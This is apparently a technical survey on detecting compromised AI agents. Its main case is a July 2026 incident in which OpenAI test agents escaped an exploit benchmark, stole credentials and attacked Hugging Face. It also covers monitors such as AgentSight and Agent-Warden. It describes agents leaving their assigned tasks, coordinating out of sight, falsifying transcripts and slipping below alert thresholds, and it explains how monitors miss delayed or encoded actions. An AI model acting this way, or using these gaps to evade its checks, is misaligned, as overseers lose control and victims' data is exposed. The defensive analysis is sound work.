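The first thing to check is the source address. Google's advisory lists 20 addresses that the attacker used, 18 of which were Tor exit points. A company has little reason to expect its chat agent to connect through Tor, so a simple rule could flag those connections. In the Cloudflare theft, the attacker used ordinary hosting companies instead, and the first address was at AWS, where Drift had an environment. A rule that looked only for unfamiliar hosting companies might have missed that connection. Cloudflare now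 recommends limiting each supplier's connection to specific addresses.

The logs also contained the client name, a label that software sends with each request to identify itself. One name in this campaign, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", was distinctive, and Google lists it as malicious. Two others belonged to common Python libraries, which many harmless scripts use. The software's author chooses the name, so an ordinary one is weak evidence that a request is legitimate.

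The queries were probably the best sign of misuse, because a website's chat agent has little reason to list every type of record, measure the size of the account and look up the API limits, let alone export the support cases in bulk. The final export took minutes, but it came four and a half days after the first login, so an alert on the earlier queries could have prevented most of the loss.

Cloudflare's account shows no one there acting on any of these signs during the theft. The company began responding on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had revoked the tokens and posted a notice on its website on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that this concerned its own account. Neither Google's advisory nor Cloudflare's timeline shows what first alerted the two suppliers.

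The signs therefore worked well for reconstructing the theft, but the case doesn't show how well they work as live alerts. Neither source reports how often legitimate integrations make similar queries or large exports, so no false positive rate can be calculated from them.

Some victims may also have lacked the necessary records. Larsen and colleagues tell customers to review Salesforce's event logs for unusual activity by the Drift user, logins by the Drift application and the queries it ran. They also suggest asking Salesforce support for the attacker's specific queries, which implies that customers could not always get these from their own logs. Cloudflare says logs of connections between different suppliers' software are essential but can be difficult to capture.

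### Application secrets and attackers' own agents

A thief who has an application's secret doesn't need to steal its tokens. In Entra ID, which handles logins for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud, an application has an identity called a service principal. The application can prove that identity with a client secret, which works like a password. Anyone with the secret can request new tokens as the application without a second factor.

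Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for such secrets using ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing. The AI agents in these attacks are the attackers' own rather than compromised agents of the victims, and the applications whose secrets they use may have nothing to do with AI.

Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October a single address used valid application credentials to sign in to several organisations' systems. In one case the attackers took data from storage accounts and from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for passwords and keys. The company that runs the login system can easily notice one address entering many customers' accounts, but each customer sees only a single unfamiliar login. This may also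 be why the warning to Cloudflare came from suppliers.

These attackers moved much faster than those who attacked Cloudflare. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, describes an agent that began extracting data from Key Vault five minutes after it started searching GitHub. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. A burst of failed requests is a useful sign, but a human reviewer would have had only those 28 seconds to respond before the agent succeeded.

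Entra ID records sign-ins by service principals in a separate log from those by people, so a team that checks only the user log will miss this activity entirely. WWT suggests alerts for four patterns:

- one identity signing in from two distant regions within minutes
- many failed logins spread across different applications' identities
- an identity gaining a permission it never had before
- a surge of new tokens for an identity that is normally quiet.

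Audit logs also record the changes an attacker makes after getting in, which were important in another recent case. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group Storm-0940 attacked the software supplier ConnectWise and abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026), a guide to finding traces of the attack, reports that the group sometimes gave itself top-level administrator rights and added secrets to other applications so that it could return. The guide recommends checking audit logs for changes to roles and application credentials, alongside the sign-in logs. This check would not have caught the Drift thief at Cloudflare, because the stolen credential already gave access to everything they took.

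These methods carry over to AI agents with little change. Datadog's *Entra Agent Id* (2026) explains that the identities Entra provides for agents produce logs in the same format as those of service principals. Datadog's ready-made rule *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* raises an alert when an agent hosted on Microsoft's platform signs in with a client secret, since such agents should use certificates or federated credentials. The rule checks only one field in the sign-in log and needs no baseline. It would not detect a thief who had stolen the type of credential the agent normally uses.

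### When the agent uses its own token

Nearly all of this evidence depends on the thief using the credential from a different place than the agent does. Suppose a visitor to Cloudflare's website had instead taken over Drift by typing instructions into the chat, and Drift had then queried Salesforce with its own token. Nobody has reported such an attack, but considering it helps identify which signs would remain.

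| Sign in the logs | Stolen token at Cloudflare | Hijacked agent using its own token |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | AWS, then DigitalOcean | The agent's usual address |
| Client name | Can reveal the thief's software | The agent's usual software |
| Type of query | Listing record types, checking API limits | Unusual only if the attacker wants something the agent doesn't normally request |
| Volume | Text of support cases in just over three minutes | Unusual only if the attacker takes a lot at once |

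Only the type and volume of the queries could still reveal the attack, and judging either requires knowing what the agent normally does. WWT argues that a service principal's behaviour barely changes from week to week, so a defender can treat any deviation as suspicious. Its example is an agent that calls the same document site and database every night. Agents that answer questions from the public or fix whatever bug comes in next behave much less regularly, so the same policy would probably produce many more false alarms for them.

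Better credential storage doesn't remove the problem either. WWT's example agent stores no secret, but it has to hold a live token in memory while it runs, and a poisoned package in its software can read that token. WWT concludes that the most useful signal in this case would be a connection to a service the agent had never called, rather than a sign-in. It also recommends logging every tool call, which could reveal a customer-support agent suddenly using an administrative interface. Those records are in the agent's own application logs, not in Entra ID. When a company buys an agent as a service, as Cloudflare did with Drift, the supplier may be the only one with them.

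## The Hugging Face intrusion: detecting an AI agent that moved between systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing internally on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. No outsider had hijacked them; they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material that would help them pass.

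The case is useful for studying compromised agents, although nobody was directing these agents and it therefore involves no prompt injection, poisoned package or malicious tool. Both companies have published detailed accounts of how the agents collected credentials and moved between clusters. The defenders also faced a familiar problem because the agents, once inside, used valid credentials and acted through Hugging Face's own programs.

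### Five days of activity, about two of them inside

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779 on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday.

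The agents spent the first two days mostly outside Hugging Face. They took over a code-testing service that someone else had left open to the internet and used it as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July in a technical report of 26 August. The AI evaluation organisation METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices, also dates the start of the attack to 11 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

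Hugging Face could count so many actions because its staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that outside base while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with the company's records. Many of the 17,600 actions happened on a machine where Hugging Face had no sensors, so its monitors had no chance to raise an alert about them.

The agents got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's dataset-processing programs, called workers, run the agents' commands. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 workers. They went from the first worker to administrator access across several Kubernetes clusters in under 13 hours.

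Hugging Face says the only customer content they read was in five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

### The credentials they collected

After the first break-in, the agents moved between systems mainly by using credentials. The table draws on OpenAI's report, noze's summary and ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026).

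| Credential | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|
| 14 users' Hugging Face tokens, found in a public dataset | Permission to publish from those users' accounts |
| Secrets in a worker's settings | Access to production data and cloud storage |
| Temporary cloud credentials belonging to a machine | The machine's own identity in the cloud and the cluster |
| Kubernetes service-account tokens | Requests to the cluster, including reads of further secrets |
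| The secret of a tool that manages access to clusters | Administrator rights in several clusters |
| A key for signing identity tokens | Valid tokens that the agents could issue themselves |
| VPN keys | Entry to the private company network |
| Credentials of a GitHub application | Permission to change internal source code |

The theft of the access tool's credential, at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, did the most damage. Several clusters shared that credential, and a configuration error had given it administrator rights, so stealing it gave the agent full access to all of them. Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own credential.

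The signing key and the VPN keys make detection particularly hard. Revoking stolen tokens does not stop an intruder who can sign new ones, so Hugging Face had to replace the signing key. The agents used the VPN keys to connect their outside base to the company's private network. An unfamiliar source address was one of the best signs of the Drift thefts, but a request that arrives through the company's own VPN can look internal. Watching for new devices on the VPN may then be more useful.

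The agents used the GitHub credentials to propose a change to a private repository, which started an automated build. OpenAI reports that the proposal was closed without reaching production. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

### How language-model triage surfaced the intrusion

Hugging Face's anomaly-detection pipeline uses a language model to triage security records, separating real signals from the daily noise. According to the company's disclosure, the correlation of several signals flagged the compromise.

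Correlation was important because few of the individual signals looked serious. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes the agents' reconnaissance as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Most of the agents' actions also failed, which made the successful ones harder to spot. In a timeline passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face describes correlating thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

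Suppose a dataset worker starts a command shell, its service account reads a secret for the first time, and the machine's cloud credential is used from a new address. A busy team might ignore any one of these events. If all three involve the same machine within an hour, a break-in is the obvious explanation. Conventional rules can combine such alerts, but only if someone anticipated the combination. A language model can process alerts from different products and identify possible connections that no rule covers.

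ZenML reports that several monitoring layers at Hugging Face produced signals and an AI security agent correlated them, but the system misjudged how critical they were and did not alert the person on call. noze instead blames a lack of correlation. Hugging Face says in its own disclosure that it found the intrusion by correlating signals, which fits ZenML's account better.

### A weekend's delay

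According to the published times, the agents entered production at some point on Saturday 11 July and controlled a whole machine in a cluster by 19:53 UTC that day. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. The time from first access to last recorded action was therefore between 42 and 62 hours.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on a Thursday and said it had detected and responded to it "earlier this week", so its staff probably began responding on Monday. The first automated signals must have come before that, and since the system failed to alert anyone, they probably went unanswered for part of the weekend.

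Hugging Face lists among its improvements alerting that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which implies that a serious alert on a Saturday did not reliably reach anyone quickly before. The agents spread from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a responder who acted within the first hour might have had only one worker to deal with. By Monday, a responder had to deal with stolen credentials across the company.

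But faster paging helps only when the system rates an alert as high-severity, and it had rated this one too low. ZenML reports that Hugging Face also added critical alerts for certain patterns of behaviour and a tool that flags tokens used from unexpected places.

The disclosure doesn't give the number of alerts the language model reviews or the number it wrongly flags. One successful but late detection isn't enough to judge how well this kind of triage works in general, or whether its false alarms would exhaust the staff it alerts at weekends.

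### Why hosted models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face also used language models to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

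The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the attack data, including live credentials, inside the company. The model rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from false leads. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The most valuable result may have been the list of stolen secrets. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of them because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. Decoding that traffic with GLM-5.2's help revealed the rest. If Hugging Face had used only the plain search to decide which credentials to replace, most of the stolen ones could have kept working.

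Refusals delayed Hugging Face, the victim of this intrusion, whereas in the Nx attack coding agents' refusals had protected some victims by obstructing the thief. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but it does not conclude that providers should remove their safety measures. Lee agrees with the recommendation, arguing that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider cannot replace a tested model.

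### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents gaining unauthorized internet access and exchanging messages through an internal package server, which agents used to install software. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, an attempt to find which services were running on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

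On 5 July, another alert led them to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, changed some of its access rules and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. In May, one team had seen the agents using the server to communicate, but this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

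Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own response began with an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. The alert concerned unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI's systems, where agents were still active. OpenAI did not yet connect it with the Hugging Face intrusion.

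On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. When they passed these on to Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same account based on OpenAI's conference talk. Hugging Face also reported that its own evidence included the hostname of OpenAI's package server. The companies had to talk to each other to explain the intrusion, because each had only part of the explanation.

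METR's findings suggest that a monitor could have learned a lot from the agents' trajectories. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR read transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and found that some agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. These transcripts were available to OpenAI, which did not notice the break-in, but not to Hugging Face, which could see it.

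Transcripts are also imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it assessed. OpenAI left the safeguards it uses on public products out of the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities, but says they would have identified the incident as unsafe. It now plans to monitor its research agents' reasoning. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or see its report before publication, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its internal alerts.

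### Signs that the intruder was an AI agent

Hugging Face's responders noticed behaviour that would be odd for a skilled human intruder. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, collected these signs from the public accounts:

- The same command appeared again seconds after it had succeeded.
- A technically strong step preceded a malformed or pointless one.
- The route was needlessly inefficient for a human, such as using production systems to solve test exercises.
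- Searches and commands contained the names of benchmark tasks.
- The records contained large amounts of incoherent or invented text.
- The intruder left encryption keys and other evidence behind.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) has a similar list and adds parallel activity. Both lists draw on the same incident, so they don't independently confirm each other. METR counted 700 agents, many of which were trying the same things at once, which helps explain the repetition. The benchmark names are unlikely to help in other cases because they came from the test these agents were taking.

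Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the action. The absence of damage therefore didn't show that the intruder lacked the access to cause it, and a defender who waits for damage before responding could be misled.

Elastic recommends using the signs as context for other alerts, not as reasons to block activity. This is sensible, especially for companies that run their own agents, because a legitimate coding agent also repeats commands and makes syntax errors. The signs may therefore show that an agent is at work without showing that it is misusing its access.

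The invented text also added to the clean-up work. Lee reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, suggests planting fake credentials and systems as bait. Legitimate programs have no reason to use a fake credential, so an attempt to use one is a much clearer signal than a failed probe. Lee says agents can't easily tell the fakes from real ones, but neither Lee's article nor Hugging Face's disclosure reports a test of this during the intrusion.

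### Host, Kubernetes and AWS rules

After the public accounts appeared, Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products. It did this in hindsight and did not measure a detection rate. Elastic states that it does not claim complete coverage. It also demonstrated its language-model triage on a replay of the attack built from mock data.

The mapping is still useful for finding the evidence each stage leaves. Host rules monitor programs and files on a machine. The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the cluster, such as reading a secret or starting a pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program). CloudTrail records requests to AWS.

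| Stage | Host rules | Kubernetes audit log | AWS CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on a worker | The worker starts a shell or a download tool | – | – |
| Collecting credentials | A program reads a service-account token or searches its settings for secrets | One identity reads many secrets quickly, or requests a new service-account token | – |
| Testing what they allow | A command-line tool contacts the cluster directly | An unusual program asks what its account may do, or receives refusals | An identity asks AWS who it is for the first time |
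| Using them elsewhere | Possible tunnelling through VPN software | An account starts a pod with access to the underlying machine | A machine's credential appears on a new network, or one token appears at several addresses |
| Sending data out | A program contacts an unusual domain or a file-sharing site | – | – |

Host rules can detect a program collecting a credential, but only the audit logs show a thief using it from another computer, so Elastic recommends combining the two. A worker may read its service-account token as part of its normal work, but if the same account then starts listing secrets across the cluster, someone has probably stolen the token.

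Some of the rules need only one event, such as the start of a pod with access to the underlying machine. Others, such as those that detect an identity's first request of a certain kind, need a baseline of earlier activity. Both kinds can raise false alarms, because Kubernetes routinely issues service-account tokens and some legitimate system software needs access to the underlying machine. A company would have to exclude these cases, and it could exclude an intruder's activity along with them.

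Rules based on a site's reputation are weakest at the last stage in the table. The agents sent commands and results through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, so a list of malicious domains would not have helped much. Elastic's rules instead detect when a program connects to a destination that is unusual for it.

### Alerting on outcomes under a trusted program

Coding agents routinely start shells, install packages and download files, and each of these actions can trigger a security rule. Elastic argues against marking the agent as trusted and ignoring its whole process tree, because anyone who took over the agent, or got it to run a script, would also be exempt from the rules. The Nx malware did something similar when it prompted victims' own coding agents to search for secrets.

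Elastic's alternative is to silence only the noisy routine steps, such as repeated package installations on a build machine, and to keep alerting on four outcomes even when an approved agent is the parent:

- A worker or web service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder.
- A program collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to explore a cluster or read its secrets.
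- A new program or an AI agent contacts an unusual destination.

An attacker can vary the commands that lead to these outcomes almost without limit, and the agents at Hugging Face tried thousands of variations. But an intruder usually needs a credential to move to another system, so rules about collecting and using credentials should stay useful longer than rules about particular commands.

The approach works less well when the outcome is part of the agent's normal job. An agent that deploys software has to read its deployment key every day. If the rule fires each time, staff will soon ignore it, but if they exempt the key, an attacker can use it without triggering the rule. Elastic's third outcome offers some protection if the attacker uses the key for something the agent doesn't normally do.

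People, like overly broad exemptions, can let unauthorized activity through because it comes from an approved source. When OpenAI's responders investigated the port sweep on 27 June, they correctly identified its source as an approved evaluation and let it continue. Agents in that evaluation had taken administrator control of the package server the day before.

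## AgentSight: linking an agent's instructions to its system calls

A rule that fires whenever an agent reads its deployment key can't distinguish a software release from a theft, because the rule isn't based on the agent's task. The task appears in the agent's exchange with its model, and the key access appears in the kernel's records. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that captures both and links them.

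### The semantic gap

Zheng and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what an agent means to do and what its programs do on the machine. In their example, a developer asks an agent to tidy up some code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page whose hidden instructions lead it to add a backdoor. The log of tool calls shows that a script ran successfully, and the log of system calls shows a shell writing to a file. Both logs could have looked the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

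*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same gap as a problem for people writing security rules. Ordinary software has layers, and each layer can enforce the rules it has the information to apply. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a broad instruction directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between where a rule about the task would naturally fit.

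### Reading the model traffic

Most agents reach their model over TLS, the encryption used for web traffic. The agent passes plain text to a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts it and decrypts the reply. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the two library functions that handle the plain text, so it can copy prompts and replies without a proxy or any change to the agent. Models often send a reply in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.

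The copy doesn't depend on the agent's own logging, so a compromised agent can't omit things from it as easily as from its own log. But removing the TLS layer doesn't reveal reasoning that the model's provider has encrypted separately.

The probes also have to find the encryption library's functions. According to the documentation for the released software, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include the library in their own executables, so the tool searches there. It can't read the Cursor code editor's traffic this way and uses the session files that Cursor saves instead. Programs written in Go or Rust may use encryption code that lacks these functions, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*.

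Live capture with eBPF also requires Linux and administrator rights. On macOS, AgentSight can use only the agents' own session files. Most of the systems infected in the Nx attack ran macOS.

### Joining the two streams

A second set of probes records program starts, file accesses and network connections. Since a busy machine produces a great many unrelated events, AgentSight keeps a list of the agent's process tree in the kernel and discards everything outside it. A program on the same machine then matches the remaining events to the model's replies, using three signals:

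- **Process tree.** The action came from the agent or from a program that it started, directly or indirectly.
- **Time.** The action came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the first section's example, the coding agent's model asks to run the setup script recommended in a bug report. The agent starts a shell a moment later, and the shell's command contains the script's name, so all three signals link the shell to the model's reply. Ten seconds later, the script opens the cloud key and connects to the internal database. By then the time window has closed, and the reply mentioned neither the key nor the database, but the process tree still links both actions to the reply through the shell.

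The links are weaker when one long-running program, such as a local MCP server, handles requests from many replies. The process tree then leads back only to the agent, so the reply has to be identified from the other two signals. If several subagents are working at once, two replies can easily arrive within the same half-second. Zheng and colleagues say the three signals establish causes "definitively", but they also describe the linking as heuristic, which is more accurate.

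### A second model as the judge

AgentSight puts the linked record in a prompt that instructs a second language model to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues chose a model because fixed rules can't anticipate every way an agent might carry out a task or an attacker might subvert one.

The second model works in parallel, so the agent doesn't wait for it, but a theft may be over before the verdict arrives. The paper doesn't report how long a verdict takes or what it costs, and both matter for a live monitor.

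The judge also has to read the attacker's text because it is part of the record. In a comparison of defences, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* marks AgentSight as lacking protection against injected text, but it reports no test of this.

### Overhead and one staged attack

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three development tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs of each.

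| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead | Overhead measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Overhead averages 2.9% in both sets, so it seems to be low. The figures for single tasks are less reliable because the number of exchanges with the model varies between runs and can change the total time more than the monitor does.

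The evidence on detection is much thinner and comes from one security test. Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt that presented a theft as a build step. The agent read a system file that lists the machine's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events from the first page request to the upload and merged them into 37. For this record, the second model output a high attack score and an explanation that the actions didn't fit the task.

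This trial shows that the whole chain can work. The probes captured the attack, the joined record was short enough for a model to read, and the model gave the right reason. But a single trial reveals very little about how often AgentSight would succeed, since a monitor that catches only one such attack in twenty would still have a 5% chance of passing. The attack was also fairly easy to judge, because building a program gives an agent no reason to send a list of accounts to a stranger. An agent that misuses its own deployment role at its usual cloud provider would be a harder test.

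The paper gives no detection rate or false positive rate. Its other two case studies cover an agent stuck in a loop and six agents interfering with each other, and it doesn't report whether the second model would have flagged either as an attack. In the six-agent case, 3,153 events remained after merging, which shows how quickly the amount to read grows.

### A larger test of combined evidence

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested the idea behind AgentSight, though not AgentSight itself. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, with and without planted attacks, and tried ten detectors on three versions of the evidence: the agent's transcript and list of tools, the system calls, and both together.

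Their score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the ten detectors' average score for three of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Transcript and tools | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies a credential into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
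| Retrieved text manipulates the agent's references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The first attack barely shows in the transcript because the tool never mentions the credential. The second changes only text, so it produces no distinctive system calls. Adding system calls to the transcript improved the average score for all twelve kinds. When King and colleagues tested detectors on attack families absent from their training data, seven of the ten did best with both kinds of evidence and the other three did best with system calls alone. The standard rules of the eBPF tool Falco scored about 0.57, barely better than guessing.

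This is good evidence for collecting both streams, but not for AgentSight's way of joining them, because the detectors received them side by side, without links between particular replies and particular system calls. The detectors also judged finished sessions, each recorded in its own container, and a company can't tell from a ranking score how many false alarms to expect each day.

Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one agent. When King and colleagues moved their detectors from Claude Code to a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.662. It relied on the number of temporary files created, and the other agent often doesn't create the temporary files that Claude Code always does.

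### Recording without blocking

AgentSight can record an attack and raise an alert, but it doesn't stop the attack. Three of its four authors later worked on a separate system, described in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), that blocks forbidden actions in the kernel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a monitor that holds system calls for a decision before they run.

The released version of AgentSight mainly shows what an agent is doing, why a run failed and what it spent money on. Its saved sessions could still be useful after an incident like Cline's, because they include the agent's prompts.

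eunomia-bpf warns that such recordings can contain prompts, replies and request headers, and tells users to treat them as sensitive. Programs usually send API keys in request headers, so an intruder who finds the recordings may find working credentials in them.

### Following data between processes and files

An attacker can break AgentSight's links by leaving code for another program to run. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a compromised agent schedules a script to run an hour later. The system's scheduler then runs the script, which connects to the attacker. AgentSight discards the scheduler's events because the scheduler is outside the agent's process tree, and the hour's delay is far longer than the time window. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a side-by-side test to future work, but their reasoning is sound.

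*Agent-Warden* (September 2026) deals with this problem by marking everything the agent has influenced. The mark starts on the agent's own process and spreads by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
3. When a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark.

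Each process or file has a value of 1 if it is marked and 0 if it isn't. If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, the new value of *v* is (*v* OR *u*). An OR never turns a 1 into a 0, so events can add marks but not remove them. Agent-Warden applies the rules only after an operation has succeeded, so a refused file access creates no false link. It attaches the mark to the kernel's record of the file instead of the file's name, so renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.

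In the test, an agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed the file. A monitoring script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, later read the file and wrote to a log. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence, but Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, could not trace the file once a program outside the agent used it.

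The researchers repeated this 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks, and all 120 runs succeeded. Every run used the same scripted chain, so the result shows that the rules work reliably on that chain, not that they cover the many other routes data can take. Overhead was 0.2% to 3.5% in a stress test that started programs and handled files in quick succession.

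Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts or classify chains as malicious, so it would need another system to raise the alert. It also doesn't follow network connections, so it misses most lateral movement between machines. Even on one machine, it misses data that programs exchange through pipes or shared memory. Its marks disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory. Agent-Warden also couldn't have tracked the planted files at Cline, where the suspected route ran through a cache shared by separate build jobs.

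The opposite problem is over-linking. Under the fourth rule, a parent process gets the mark even if it never used its child's output, and then passes the mark to every file it writes. On a machine that runs for weeks, a mark could spread to so many programs that it no longer helps an investigator. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, instead starts its marks from sensitive files and uses them to decide which network connections to allow.

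AgentLoupe, built by Bao and colleagues, combines this approach with AgentSight's reading of model traffic. Its marks carry a number for the model interaction that led to the action, and they travel through network sockets as well as files. Each new prompt gets a new number with a reference to the old one, which limits over-linking. AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script back to the original request, and did the same for an instruction that one session left in a file for a later one to read. The added tracking raised overhead to 4.5–8%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the marks create false links or miss real ones.

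## AgentSentinel and AgentBouncer: judging system calls after or before they run

AgentSight passes its record to a second language model but lets the agent keep running while that model reads it. Two other systems let a second model stop the agent. AgentSentinel, presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025, kills a process when a model judges one of its actions unsafe. AgentBouncer, from November 2026, makes each system call wait for permission. The timing matters because a single system call can delete a file, and killing the process afterwards doesn't restore it.

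### How AgentSentinel reaches a verdict

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for computer-use agents, which can operate a whole computer much as a person would. A small addition to the agent's code sends the conversation to a monitoring server just before each tool call starts. In the kernel, 16 probes watch the agent's process tree for events such as program starts, file openings and deletions, and network connections.

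When a probe reports a sensitive event, AgentSentinel suspends the process while it checks whether the event is safe. It tries fixed rules first, then a cache of earlier verdicts, and finally a language model. The model receives a summary of the task, the event itself, and the chain of processes that led to it, including the files they opened and the connections they made. If the model classifies the event as safe, the process resumes. Otherwise, AgentSentinel kills the process and adds a security alert to the tool's error message.

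In a test on 60 tasks, 4,990 events needed a verdict. The rules settled 56% of them, the cache 14% and the model 30%.

A process that stays suspended for too long can make its tool time out, so Hu and colleagues gave each process a total of 110 seconds for audits. Once a process has used up that time, AgentSentinel only logs its actions. The limit keeps the agent working, but a tool call with many sensitive operations can reach it before finishing, which leaves the remaining operations unprotected.

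### When the kill comes too late

Hu and colleagues write that AgentSentinel suspends sensitive operations until the audit is complete, but *AgentBouncer* describes AgentSentinel as judging events after they occur. Hu and colleagues' formal model is compatible with the second description, since it allows a tool to partly affect the machine before AgentSentinel stops it.

Tetragon's *Enforcement*, a documentation page for the eBPF tool, suggests how both descriptions could be true. To stop an action, Tetragon can override the system call, so that the call never runs and the program receives an error, or send a signal that kills the process. The signal doesn't always stop the operation that triggered it, so a program killed during a write may still get its data into the file. The page recommends combining the two methods when the operation must not complete. Suspending a process would also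 fail to stop the operation if the pause took effect only afterward.

Killing a program also has an advantage, because a program that keeps running after a refusal can try something else. ActPlane can either refuse an action or kill the program, and Zheng and colleagues recommend killing a compromised agent that writes outside its permitted area.

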